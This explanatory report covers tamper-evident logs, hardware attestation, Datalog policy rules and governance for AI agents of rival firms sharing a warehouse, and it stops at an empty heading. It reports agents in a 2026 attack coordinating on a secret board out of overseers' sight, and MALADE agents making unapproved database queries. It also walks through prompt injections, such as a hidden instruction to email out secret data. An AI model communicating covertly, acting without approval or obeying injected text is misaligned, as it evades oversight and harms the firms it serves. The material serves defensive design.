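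Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. A site's real owner can monitor the logs and spot a certificate given to an impostor, although the logs don't prevent an issuer from giving one. The firms in the warehouse need to monitor their log too. If the company books a pallet in A's name, the false entry will have a valid inclusion proof, and A will find it only by regularly reading every entry under its name.

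Merkle trees need little computing power. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second, including signatures, on a single processor core. The tree added 13.6 GB to a 14.0 GB log, roughly doubling the storage. The test used ordinary server logs (repeated 20 times to reach 80 million events) rather than agents' decision records, but a warehouse would need less than this capacity.

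People still have to request the proofs. If the company knows nobody will check a root, it can tamper with whatever that root covers. Random checks are a reasonable compromise against repeated cheating. If the firms check one root in ten, a company that cheats on 20 roots has only about a 12% chance of escaping detection (0.9 to the power of 20). But a company that cheats once has a 90% chance, so the firms should check every root if a single hidden booking could cause a fire.

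### Catching two versions of one log

Haeberlen and colleagues give an example similar to the warehouse. A server has 10 units of storage and grants one client's request for 8 units and another's for 5. It keeps a separate log for each client, and neither log shows more than 10 units allocated. Each client sees correct behaviour, and they can discover that the server has allocated 13 units only by comparing what they received.

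Merkle trees alone don't solve this. The company could build one tree for A and another for B, and each would yield valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could defeat their checks this way, and that without some further mechanism users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

A and B can check whether the company kept two versions of the log by comparing the signed roots they received. If the roots differ for logs of the same length, they prove that it did. If the lengths differ, A and B can demand a consistency proof between the two roots, which the company can't produce if the versions have diverged. The firms could send each other every root they receive, or the company could publish its roots where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

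Competitors may not bother to exchange roots, though, and a firm that joins next year will have no old roots to compare. They need a witness, independent of the company, who collects roots from all the firms and demands proofs that connect them. The witness can also countersign each root after checking it. If the firms accept only countersigned roots, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting ones, the company can't get a second version accepted. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) proposes witness-countersigned logs for AI agents, but it is a pseudonymous draft that no standards body has adopted.

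A witness can be dishonest too, so larger systems need several. In PeerReview, every participant has its own set of witnesses, and the system works as long as the participant or at least one of its witnesses is honest. Suppose there are 100 companies, of which at most 10 are dishonest. Ten witnesses per company guarantee detection, and four chosen at random are nearly as good. The chance that all four of a company's witnesses are dishonest is about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the chance of this happening to any of the 100 companies is about 1%.

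The guarantee also increases network traffic. If PeerReview has to detect every instance of misbehaviour, its message overhead grows with the square of the number of participants, which limited it to hundreds of participants in the experiments. The extra traffic hardly matters for three firms and one booking service.

### Events missing from the log

Receipts also help with missing events. In PeerReview, each message carries a signed commitment that the sender has logged it, and the recipient must return a similar commitment. If the booking service never acknowledges firm A's request, A gives the request to the service's witnesses, who pass it on. Until the service replies, the others regard it as "suspected". They can't treat its silence as proof of a refusal, because a slow network looks the same. Still, the company running the service can't leave an honest firm's request out of its log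 without anyone noticing.

The company can leave an entry out of its log if the other side agrees. Suppose the company and firm C arrange by phone to bring in a pallet at night. Neither will complain about a missing receipt, and nobody else knows that there should be one. Haeberlen and colleagues accept this limit, and argue that a fault which no honest participant can observe has little practical relevance. That is reasonable for a computer network, where everything that matters arrives as a message, but not for a warehouse, where an unrecorded pallet of solvent is still a fire risk. The firms would need a separate source of evidence, such as a scanner at the loading door, and someone to compare its count with the log.

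Agents can also communicate outside the recorded channels. METR found that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their secret board. A log at the booking service would not contain such messages, and its hashes would still match.

Even a complete log can contain false statements. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If A's agent declares paint thinner as water-based paint, the service will record exactly what it received, and the false declaration will always have a valid proof. To find the error, someone has to check outside the log, for example by opening the pallet.

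Witnesses can at least check what the service did with the inputs. In PeerReview, they feed a participant's recorded inputs into a reference copy of its software and compare the outputs with the log. If the policy engine added 1 to 10 and returned "allow", the replay would expose it. This check requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, so it suits the policy engine but not an agent whose language model may answer differently each time.

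### Hardware attestation and TRACE

The firms may also want to know which software wrote the log. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the computer's operator can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expected. If that software records every booking and bookings can't be made any other way, the company can't skip an entry without changing the software, which would change the hash.

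TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification that applies this idea to AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governing the specification. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's description on the Python package index, includes a sample record. The record's main parts are below, with the questions that each leaves open.

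| Part | Contents | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Processor type and a hash of the software environment | Whether the software does what its users want |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the model's weights | How the model will behave |
| Policy | Version and hash of the rules, and whether the software enforces them | Whether the rules are adequate |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Whether someone chose the right label |
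| Tool transcript | One hash covering the tool calls, and the number of calls | What the calls were, unless the owner supplies the transcript |
| Appraisal | A verdict, the verifier who gave it and the policy it applied | Whether the verifier is reliable |

TRACE takes its three roles from an existing internet standard (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). In the warehouse, the attester would be the machine that runs firm A's agent and produces the evidence. The verifier checks this evidence and gives a verdict. The relying party, here the warehouse or another firm, decides whether to act on the verdict. In the sample record, the verifier is an outside service and its verdict is "affirming".

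According to the project description, a reader can verify each field without contacting whoever issued the record. But the reader must still trust the processor's manufacturer, the person who examined the software behind the hash, the physical security of the machine and, if they rely on the verdict, the verifier. Crosby and Wallach note that systems based on trusted hardware depend on protecting it from an attacker with complete physical access, and A may have that access if its computer is in its own building. If A rents its language model over the internet, A's processor can't measure the weights on the vendor's machines, so the field for the weights depends on evidence from the vendor.

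A TRACE record with a count of three shows that the attested software counted three tool calls. It doesn't show what happened in the warehouse afterwards, or what the agent did through a channel that the software doesn't monitor. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far in claiming that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did".

The firms would gain more from attesting the booking service than from attesting the agents. All three rely on the service, so they could examine its software together once, then check that it is still running that software with the agreed rule set. Attesting the agents would require each firm to use suitable hardware, and version 0.1 supports only certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia platforms and OPAQUE's own.

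It is also early to depend on TRACE. According to its project description, it is a "Developer Preview" and may change incompatibly before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this doesn't show how many companies use it. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose another format for recording agents' sessions and messages, but it is also still a draft.

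### Keeping secrets from competitors

A log that everyone can read is the easiest to check, but A won't want B to see when it is stocking up for a new product. A witness who only compares roots doesn't need to read any entries. Roots and consistency proofs consist of hashes, so the witness learns little more than how many entries the log has and when it grew. The firms can therefore detect altered entries, deleted entries and double logs while giving up almost no secrecy. Replaying the policy engine's decisions, however, requires the actual inputs. PeerReview can substitute hashes for the parts of a message that the software never examines, but the witness sees everything else. Competitors could safely witness the roots, but they should leave the replay to an independent auditor.

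The simplest protection for the entries themselves is a commitment. The shared log contains a hash of A's booking, while A and the booking service keep the original. In a dispute, A reveals the booking and everyone checks that it matches the hash. The hash must also cover a long random number that A keeps secret. Otherwise B could hash every possible booking and see which one matches. With 10 possible quantities, 500 products and 365 start dates, there are only 1,825,000, which a laptop could hash in seconds.

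Commitments make the log much less useful for everyday monitoring. B can see that A committed to something at 14:02, but not whether the booking was for paint thinner or cardboard, or whether it stayed within the limit. If A loses the random number, nobody can check the entry.

Crosby and Wallach offer a compromise in which a firm encrypts its entry but signs a few public attributes. Each hash in the Merkle tree then comes with a combined attribute for all the entries below it, such as the highest value. The warehouse could count +1 for each flammable pallet that arrives and −1 for each that leaves, so everyone could see the current total at the root without reading the bookings. The company couldn't invent a departure for A, because A signs its own attributes, but C could sign a false departure to make room for itself. The firms also have to choose the attributes before the log starts, as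 they can't change them afterwards. With only three firms, B can subtract its own pallets from the total and learn how many A and C have together.

Selective disclosure gives a firm more control over what it reveals later. The service makes a separate commitment for each field instead of one for the whole record. A can then show an inspector the quantity and hazard class without revealing the product's name. Ten fields would need only 320 bytes of hashes per record. But A will prefer to open the fields that help its case, so the firms should agree in advance which fields each of them must open, to whom and after what kind of event.

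An auditor who can read everything avoids this problem. Crosby and Wallach suggest that accounting firms could run auditing systems against their customers' logs. In the warehouse, the auditor could recalculate every decision and report only that 412 bookings were correct and one was not. But the owners would then know only what the auditor chose to check and report, and a leak from the auditor could expose all their secrets.

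Deletion is harder to combine with a log that is only supposed to grow. The record of A's delegation might include a manager's name, which privacy law or A's own policy may later require A to delete. The best precaution is to keep the name out of the shared log and store only a commitment there, which is a hash of the name and a random number. A can later destroy the name and the random number without breaking any hashes, but then nobody can prove who authorised the agent. Lawyers would also need to judge whether the remaining hash satisfies a particular deletion law.

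If whole log entries must be deleted, the company can use Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" to prove that it removed only what it was allowed to. The firms mark the entries that the company must keep. The tree carries these marks upwards, so the company can discard any branch without a mark and keep only the hash and attributes at its top. In a test on four million events, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the events from one server, which removed 98.08% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes.

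After such a deletion, the company can no longer produce proofs for the roots it signed within the deleted stretch, so the firms must finish checking those roots beforehand.

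## Writing constraints that every agent can be checked against

A log that nobody can secretly change shows what the policy engine decided, but the firms can only tell whether a decision was right if they agree on what the rule means. Suppose their contract contains the sentence "The warehouse may hold at most 10 pallets of flammable goods." Firm C sells perfume, which is mostly alcohol and burns easily. Both firms follow the rule as they understand it, but the warehouse company counts perfume towards the limit and C's agent doesn't, because C classes it as a cosmetic.

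To turn the sentence into a shared constraint, the firms have to agree on:

- a vocabulary, so that "flammable" and "pallet" mean the same thing in every request
- the source of each fact, such as the booking service's own table for the number of reserved spaces
- one evaluation procedure, so that the same rule and the same facts give the same decision whoever runs the check
- a default decision for actions that no rule covers

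Agreeing on a shared vocabulary takes some work because each firm's software already has its own. Firm A's software may label a hazard "class 3" where firm B's has a tick box for "solvent". *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting events from different agents into one format that lists who is acting, the action, the resource and the context. The design is for large companies with many kinds of software, but the warehouse could do the same job with a single booking form with fixed fields.

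The evaluation procedure has to be deterministic, as Kaptein and colleagues argue, because otherwise an auditor can't reproduce a decision from the log. That is a good reason not to have a language model reinterpret the contract sentence at each booking, since it might count perfume for one booking and not for another.

### From a sentence to a rule

The sentence looks precise because it contains a number, but the firms have to settle several points before a computer can apply it.

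| Wording | What it leaves open | What the firms might decide |
|---|---|---|
| "flammable" | Which products count? | Any product whose safety sheet gives a flash point of 60 °C or lower |
| "pallets" | Does a pallet of cardboard with two cartons of paint thinner count? | Yes, as one |
| "hold" | Do reserved spaces count before the goods arrive? | Yes, from the first day of the booking to the last |
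| "the warehouse" | Does the company's own floor polish count? | Yes |
| "at most 10" | At the moment of booking, or throughout the stay? | On every day that the booking covers |

Suppose the firms have 7 fully flammable pallets in the building and 2 more due tomorrow, 1 mixed pallet contains some thinner, and the company keeps 1 pallet of floor polish. The total is anywhere from 7 to 11, depending on how the rule is read, so the same building is either well within the limit or over it.

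With the decisions in the table, the firms can write the limit as a rule. The notation below is a simplified form of Datalog, a language developed for querying databases. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
Deny(a) :- Booking(a), Flammable(a), Covers(a, day),
           Reserved(day) + Quantity(a) > 10.
```

In words, the engine refuses action *a* if it is a booking, the goods are flammable, and the flammable pallets already reserved plus the new ones exceed 10 on at least one day of the booking. Suppose Firm A wants to store one pallet of paint thinner from 9 to 16 November. If 6 flammable pallets are already reserved for each of those days, the total is 7 and the rule doesn't apply. If 10 are already reserved for 12 November, the total for that day is 11 and the engine refuses the booking. Version 2 of the rule set lowers the limit to 8, which only requires changing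 that number.

Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so the booking service has to calculate each day's total and supply it as a fact. It has to do the same for A's own limit of 2 flammable pallets a day.

A booking that this rule doesn't refuse still needs permission, which the firms could give with a second rule that allows any booking from a registered agent. But C's agent might then ask to swap two pallets between shelves, which neither rule covers. A default applies when no rule does, and the sensible default here is to refuse anything that moves goods and allow harmless requests such as reading the opening hours. The firms also need to decide what happens if the policy engine stops responding. Kaptein and colleagues think every action should then be blocked wherever regulation demands a guarantee, which means an engine failure stops all bookings.

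### What a rule can take into account

The pallet limit depends on the state of the building. Other constraints depend on what an agent has already done, and Kaptein and colleagues offer a general form that covers both. They write each policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

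| Input | Meaning | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent and its registered details | Firm A's booking agent, release 3.2 |
| P | The path, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far in this task | It read the safety sheet, then asked for the count |
| s\* | The proposed action | Store one pallet of paint thinner |
| Σ | Shared state, meaning facts that no single agent's path contains | Flammable pallets reserved on each day |

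In these terms, an ordinary access permission is a function of A and the type of action alone.

In the bank with the information barrier, the advisory agent is allowed both to read deal files and to delegate tasks to the trading agent, so permissions alone can't stop it from doing one after the other.

With the four-input function, the policy engine records in the shared state that the advisory agent has read data from the deal side. If the agent then proposes to delegate a task to the trading side, the barrier policy returns 1 because of that record, and the engine can block the delegation. If the agent delegates the same task before it has read any deal file, the policy returns 0. The bank could get the same protection from permissions only by banning all delegation between the two agents, including harmless delegation.

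The paper has no experiment to support its argument, so it doesn't show how often agents cross a barrier or how well an engine would catch them. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company that builds the engine the paper describes.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the framework. Each policy returns a probability π that an action is a violation, and the engine combines these into one score, 1 minus the product of all the (1 − π). If ten policies each return 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. An engine set to block at 0.3 would refuse the action even though no policy put the chance of a violation above 5%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings that nobody has compared with actual violation rates. The combined score is also a true probability only if the violations are independent, which is unlikely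 for ten policies about the same action. Rival firms would do better with rules that return only 0 or 1, because Firm B can check whether 11 is more than 10 but has no way to check a score of 0.40.

When the agents have different owners, the booking service can check the requests it receives, but the rest of the path is on A's computers. If a shared rule depends on what A's agent read beforehand, A has to report it, and the other firms have to trust the report. The firms should therefore base shared rules on the request and the shared state wherever they can.

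### How FORGE applies a rule

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, enforces rules about paths in running software. It works in these steps:

1. FORGE attaches to the places where an agent calls its language model or its tools. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in an event graph, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it back.
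3. It collects the relevant facts, which describe the action, the identity behind it (which FORGE verifies itself) and everything in the graph that led up to it.
4. It works out every conclusion that follows from the facts and the rules.
5. If "deny" is among the conclusions, it blocks the action and tells the agent why. If only "allow" is there, it lets the action through. If neither is there, the default applies.

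The supplier's document with a hidden instruction to email out internal data shows the fourth step. The rules, with simplified names, are:

```
Suspect(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Suspect(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Suspect(y).
Secret(x)  :- FromSecretFile(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- SendsOutside(x), Suspect(x), Secret(x).
```

Call the document's text event 3, the request for the secret file event 4, the file's contents event 5 and the attempted email event 6. Each depends on the one before it. FORGE starts with three labels: event 3 came from outside, event 5 came from a secret file, and event 6 sends something outside. It then derives the rest:

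- Event 3 is suspect, by the first rule.
- Event 4 depends on event 3, so it is suspect too. The same rule then makes event 5 suspect, and then event 6.
- Event 5 is secret, and event 6 depends on it, so event 6 is secret.
- Event 6 sends something outside and is both suspect and secret, so FORGE blocks it.

The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning that they refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of any length. A rule that looked back only two steps would miss the document here, and an attacker could get around a longer fixed limit by adding steps. Although recursion can make a program run forever, Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts and always gives one result.

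If another rule allowed any email that a manager has approved, and a manager had approved this one, FORGE would derive both "allow" and "deny", and the denial would take precedence. A new permission therefore can't weaken an existing ban. Anyone who can add a ban can also stop the others' actions, so the firms need to decide who may add one and how to handle rules that contradict each other.

The checks are fast enough that delay is no reason to skip them. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds including the round trip to the agent's software. A language model usually takes seconds to produce its next step.

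### What FORGE achieved in tests

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material it reads. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each setup had 485 runs without an attack and 4,745 with one. Every setup below also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

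| Added protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, judging everything the agent has read | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, judging each detail of the action | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

Both sets of FORGE rules stopped nearly all attacks, but one allowed much more ordinary work. The stricter set blocks any consequential action once the agent has read something untrustworthy. The other set checks where the action's details came from, so the agent may still write to an address the user supplied, even after reading a suspicious page. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under this set as under the stricter one, but still about a quarter fewer than with no added protection.

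The 0.2% is 10 attacks out of 4,745. In all 10, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, and FORGE checks only an agent's actions, not what it tells its user. The benchmark's standard attacks also don't adapt to FORGE's rules, whereas a determined attacker would.

The multi-agent test used MALADE, a system in which five specialised agents assess whether drugs cause particular health effects. The rule required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before querying the drug-label database of the FDA, the American drug regulator, and to get it again in each new session. The test ran 15 trials without FORGE and 15 with it. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries, with at least one in every trial. With FORGE, they attempted 40, and FORGE blocked them all. The agents then asked for approval and tried again. They reached the correct answer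 in every trial with and without FORGE, but the average trial time rose from 59.4 seconds to 67.3 with FORGE.

A refusal can help an agent finish its task. An agent that tries to cancel a ticket against the airline's rules gets an explanation and can correct itself before the mistake takes effect. In simulated airline customer service with newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. In retail, the rate barely changed, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

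Given these results, the warehouse could plausibly enforce exact rules with little delay. But one operator ran all five agents in MALADE and could install FORGE inside each of them, whereas Firm A can't install anything inside B's agent.

### Checking contributions together

Suppose firm B stores bleach and firm A stores an acid-based rust remover. The warehouse accepts both products, but if they leak and mix, they give off chlorine gas. The warehouse would find nothing wrong with either booking on its own, so it can find the danger only by checking the two together.

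*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with information. For example, one agent passes on the digits 12, another passes on 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes to send it to someone. Neither of the first two messages contains the code, so a check that searches each message for it lets both through.

The researchers split protected records among several agents and kept the final proposal, the messages and the permissions the same. They changed only whether the check was applied to each contribution separately or to all of them together.

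| | Contributions checked separately | Contributions checked together |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions that went ahead | 413 of 480 | 0 of 480 |
| Authorised actions that went ahead | 459 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

The second row matters because a system that refused everything would also let no prohibited actions through. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as a success only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorised one. In a related experiment, each trial contained two similar values, one the agent had to send and one it was forbidden to send. A check based only on the type of content never handled both values correctly. When the check identified the particular value and the software enforced the decision, the success rate rose to about 99%.

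The researchers built the cases for the main experiment and confirmed beforehand that each fragment would pass a separate check. The 413 therefore shows that separate checks can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary work. When language models wrote the messages themselves, the final agent assembled the prohibited value in only 3 of 60 cases, and the joint check blocked all 3. That number is low partly because the agents weren't very good at the job, completing the authorised use in only 15 of the 60 cases.

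A joint check also requires a checker with access to all the contributions. In the warehouse, the two firms have to tell the policy engine that A's product is an acid and B's is a bleach, even if they hide this from each other. The request can omit names and prices but must include the hazard class.

### Wrong and missing facts

An engine can apply a rule correctly and still get the wrong answer if the facts are wrong. Palumbo and colleagues promise only that FORGE will enforce the rules if every relevant action passes through it and the facts are accurate. Neither the engine nor the log detects a false declaration about a pallet.

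Missing facts are harder to notice. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. Firm B also sells cleaning sprays, and the safety sheet for a spray can may give no flash point because the propellant is a gas. The engine then can't conclude that the sprays are flammable, so the limit doesn't apply to them and B could store any number. The firms could reverse the burden of proof with another rule:

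```
Deny(a) :- Booking(a), not HasFlashPoint(a).
```

This stops the sprays, but it also stops cardboard, which has no flash point either. The firms would have to keep a list of exempt products, and the engine would block some harmless ones until someone added them to the list.

Zhang and colleagues had to make a similar choice. When they split records among as many agents as possible, the joint check couldn't identify which record the fragments belonged to in 19 of 168 cases, although every fragment was available. They allowed an action if the check couldn't identify the record. Blocking all such actions would have been safer but would also have stopped authorised ones.

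The best remedy is to take each fact from a source that doesn't gain if the fact is wrong, such as a scanner at the loading door instead of the firm that wants the space. For dangerous goods, the firms should also refuse a booking when a fact is missing, since a delayed pallet does much less harm than a fire. A fact can also go out of date just after the engine checks it, so the booking service needs a further safeguard when several agents book at once.

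### Rules that leave something out

Even when the facts used to check a rule are correct, the rule may lack a condition that its writers intended. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a hotel in Paris below a certain price, but a hidden instruction told the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. Palumbo and colleagues' rules checked that the hotel came from a trusted list and that the user had asked for a booking, but they didn't check the price. In 3 runs without the repeated reminder of the user's request, FORGE allowed the booking.

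Their hand-written airline rules contain a similar gap. The agent must have the customer's confirmation before it changes a reservation. But the confirmation can come at any earlier point in the conversation and needn't refer to that reservation, so a "yes" to one change could count as consent to another.

The warehouse's rule counts pallets, although the fire risk depends on how much liquid is on them. A pallet with a 1,000-litre tank of solvent counts the same as a pallet of perfume samples. All three firms could obey the rule and still store far more flammable liquid in the building than the fire brigade expected.

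Palumbo and colleagues reply that writing the right rule is a separate job from enforcing it. Exact rules are easier to get right, because software can check them for contradictions and redundancy and list the conditions under which an action would be allowed. One condition might be "a booking passes if the total is 10 pallets or fewer, whatever their size". Somebody still has to read that line and realise it's a problem, but the problem is much easier to spot there than in a contract.

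### Errors in translation

Most constraints start out in ordinary language, and firms will be tempted to let a language model translate them. Palumbo and colleagues tried this five times with the airline's rules. Their software numbered each original requirement and linked every translated rule to one. It had a model describe each translated rule in words without seeing the original, so that the software could compare the description with the requirement. It then revised the translated rules until their results matched those of a model acting as judge for every recorded decision.

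All five translations passed these checks. The researchers then ran each one on three new tasks, five times per task. Two translations succeeded in all 15 trials, as the hand-written rules did. The others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures had nearly the same cause. The airline accepts reasons such as illness or bad weather when a customer cancels under travel insurance, but customers can also cancel on other grounds, for instance within 24 hours of booking. The translated rules required an accepted reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm it, so FORGE refused customers who were entitled to cancel. The checks missed the error because the recorded conversations contained only three attempts to cancel. All three broke the airline's rules, so even a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions.

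The warehouse should therefore test its rule on a tenth pallet, which the engine must accept, and an eleventh, which it must refuse. The people who write these test cases shouldn't rely on the model that translated the rule. In the airline experiment, the same model both translated and judged, so it could misread a sentence the same way twice without anyone noticing.

### Requirements that resist exact wording

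The firms might also want the ten flammable spaces shared "fairly". Suppose A asks for 2 spaces, B for 6 and C for 5, which makes 13. At least three exact rules have some claim to be fair:

| Rule | A gets | B gets | C gets | Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (B asks first, then C, then A) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Equal shares, with unused spaces passed on | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
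| Shares in proportion to rent (A pays 50%, B 30%, C 20%), with unused spaces kept free | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A policy engine can apply any of these rules, but it can't determine which one is fair. B will prefer the first and A will object to it. Writing exact rules forces the firms to have this disagreement before bookings begin, when nobody yet knows who will be short of space.

Some requirements depend on judgement even after the parties agree on their purpose. Palumbo and colleagues describe a personal assistant that may tell a manager when its user, Alex, is free, but not why he is busy. No list of forbidden words would cover every private reason, so their rule calls a language model to judge whether the reply gives a reason, and treats its answer as a fact. FORGE blocked the assistant's first reply because it mentioned medical appointments and stress, then allowed a second that gave only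 times. The model could still misjudge a cleverly worded reply, and nobody has measured how often this would happen under attack.

A more dependable rule specifies a procedure and leaves the judgement to a person. In another part of the same system, the assistant may not share details of an unreleased product with a client until a vice-president approves. The vice-president decides whether sharing is wise, and FORGE checks only that the approval exists. The warehouse could likewise enforce equal shares automatically and require its manager's approval for anything above a firm's share.

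A firm could still follow such a rule and defeat its purpose, for example by booking its full share every week and cancelling at the last minute so that its rivals can't use the space. No single booking would look wrong, so people have to review the log every few months for patterns like this. Once they find one, they can usually write an exact rule against it, such as a limit on late cancellations.

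## Who may set rules, and what happens when rules contradict

Exact rules and accurate facts don't settle who may write the rules. If firm B could add "no paint on weekdays", the policy engine would enforce it against firm A as strictly as it enforces the fire limit.

### Three ways to share authority

The warehouse company could set all the rules, the three firms could agree on them jointly, or each firm could keep its own rules above a common minimum.

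| | Company sets the rules | Firms decide jointly | Own rules above a common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change a rule? | The company, after the notice its contract requires | The firms, by a vote | The firms together for the minimum, each firm alone for its own agent |
| Can a firm refuse a change? | Only by leaving | Yes if votes must be unanimous, otherwise only with allies | As in a joint vote for the minimum, and always for its own rules |
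| Where can it appeal? | To the company, then to a court | To an arbitrator named in the agreement | To the arbitrator about the minimum |
| Who runs the log and policy engine? | The company | An operator that the firms appoint | The appointed operator for the minimum, each firm for its own rules |

A firm leaves in much the same way in all three. It gives notice, but the shared rules have to apply to its agent until its last pallet is out of the building, and its old entries have to stay in the log in case of a later dispute.

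The company can act fastest. If the fire brigade lowers the limit to 8, it can change the rule the same day without asking three competitors. But the company also earns money on every pallet, and it would write the rules, apply them and keep the record of how it applied them, so independent witnesses for the log matter most in this arrangement. The threat to leave protects a firm only if another warehouse nearby accepts flammable goods.

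Joint decisions protect the firms from the company, but they don't protect anyone else. All three firms want more space, so they might vote to raise the fire limit to 15. The warehouse staff and the neighbours would bear much of the risk but have no vote.

With a common minimum, the firms have less to agree on. Kampik and colleagues give a similar example from vaccination, in which each country follows its own health policy, but every EU member state would recognise a certificate proposed by the European Commission. In the warehouse, the minimum could contain the fire limit, the shared vocabulary, the log fields and the procedure for changes. Firm A would still decide its own limit of 2 flammable pallets a day.

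A common minimum probably suits the warehouse best, as long as the firms can't vote to loosen the fire limit. A firm's own rules can be stricter than the minimum without conflict, because the agent just has to pass both checks. The rules conflict when a firm requires something the minimum forbids.

### Changing rules through a higher-level procedure

Any joint arrangement needs a way to change the rules. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) presents one that lets agents change the rules of an activity while taking part in it. It is designed for agents that belong to parties with competing interests and whose internal workings outsiders can't inspect.

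His example has three levels:

- **Level 0** is the activity itself. Agents ask to use a shared resource, and a chair decides who gets it.
- **Level 1** is a vote on changing the rules of level 0.
- **Level 2** is a vote on changing the voting rule of level 1.

A designer could add more levels, but the top one always has fixed rules because no procedure exists above it.

Some rules at the lower levels are fixed too. The designer lists the parts that agents may change and the options for each. In the example, agents can change how the chair picks the next agent to use the resource (4 options), how many times in a row the same agent may get it (3 options), and what that agent may do with it (2 options). That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rule sets, few enough for software to check them all in advance. Artikis excludes rule sets that give an agent priority for requesting a particular use but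 then let it use the resource for something else.

A change to the level 0 rules goes through these steps:

1. An agent proposes one of the other rule sets. The proposal counts only if that rule set passed the advance check and no other vote is under way at the same level. The chair can't propose changes.
2. Another agent seconds the proposal. If nobody does, it lapses.
3. If nobody objects, the change takes effect without a vote.
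4. If an agent objects, the two sides argue their cases and the agents vote. Agents under sanction for breaking a rule can't vote.
5. The chair counts the votes and declares the result.

Artikis distinguishes the power to do something from permission to do it. An agent has the power to propose a rule change if the system will treat its proposal as valid. It has permission if it can make the proposal without being penalized. An agent may have the power but lack permission, for instance because the proposed rules differ too much from the current ones or would probably make the system work less well.

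The paper follows one rule change through the whole procedure. Six agents share a processor on a first-come, first-served basis, and any change needs 75% of the votes. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 are waiting, in that order. Agents 3 and 5 would prefer a random draw, which might get them the processor sooner, but they expect to fall short of 75%, so they first try to change the voting rule.

| Proposal | Votes | In favour | Needed | Result |
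|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3: require only a simple majority at level 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 75% | Carried |
| Agent 5: replace the queue with a random draw | 3 to 2 | 60% | More than 50% | Carried |

Agent 5 didn't have permission to propose the random draw, because the system predicted that the draw would work less well than the queue. As a penalty, agent 5 lost its vote, but the change took effect anyway. The chair then gave the processor to agent 3, which had been third in line.

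The random draw would have failed under the original rule, even with agent 5's vote, because 4 to 2 is only 67%. Agent 2 helped pass the simple majority rule, then opposed the random draw and lost under that rule. If agent 2 had opposed the simple majority rule, that proposal would also have ended 4 to 2 and failed.

The warehouse firms could make the same mistake. With three voters, a 75% requirement gives each firm a veto, since two votes out of three are only 67%. Switching to a simple majority removes every veto, though it may look like a technicality. Suppose B usually books early and gets 6 of the 10 flammable spaces. Once B has agreed to simple majorities, A and C can vote for equal shares, which might leave B with 4. The firms should therefore require unanimity for any change to the voting rule, and have people, not agents, cast those votes.

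The penalty for agent 5 didn't undo the change, either. To rule out a change altogether, such as raising the fire limit, the firms should withhold the power to propose it. The software will then ignore any such proposal, even if a firm is willing to accept a penalty.

Artikis used automated reasoning software to prove some properties of the procedure, such as that it never obliges an agent to propose a change while also forbidding it to do so. He chose the thresholds arbitrarily and scripted the agents' moves, so his results show that the procedure's rules are consistent but provide no evidence that companies or language models would use it wisely. Getting an agreed change to agents that are halfway through a task is a separate problem.

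### What counts as a contradiction

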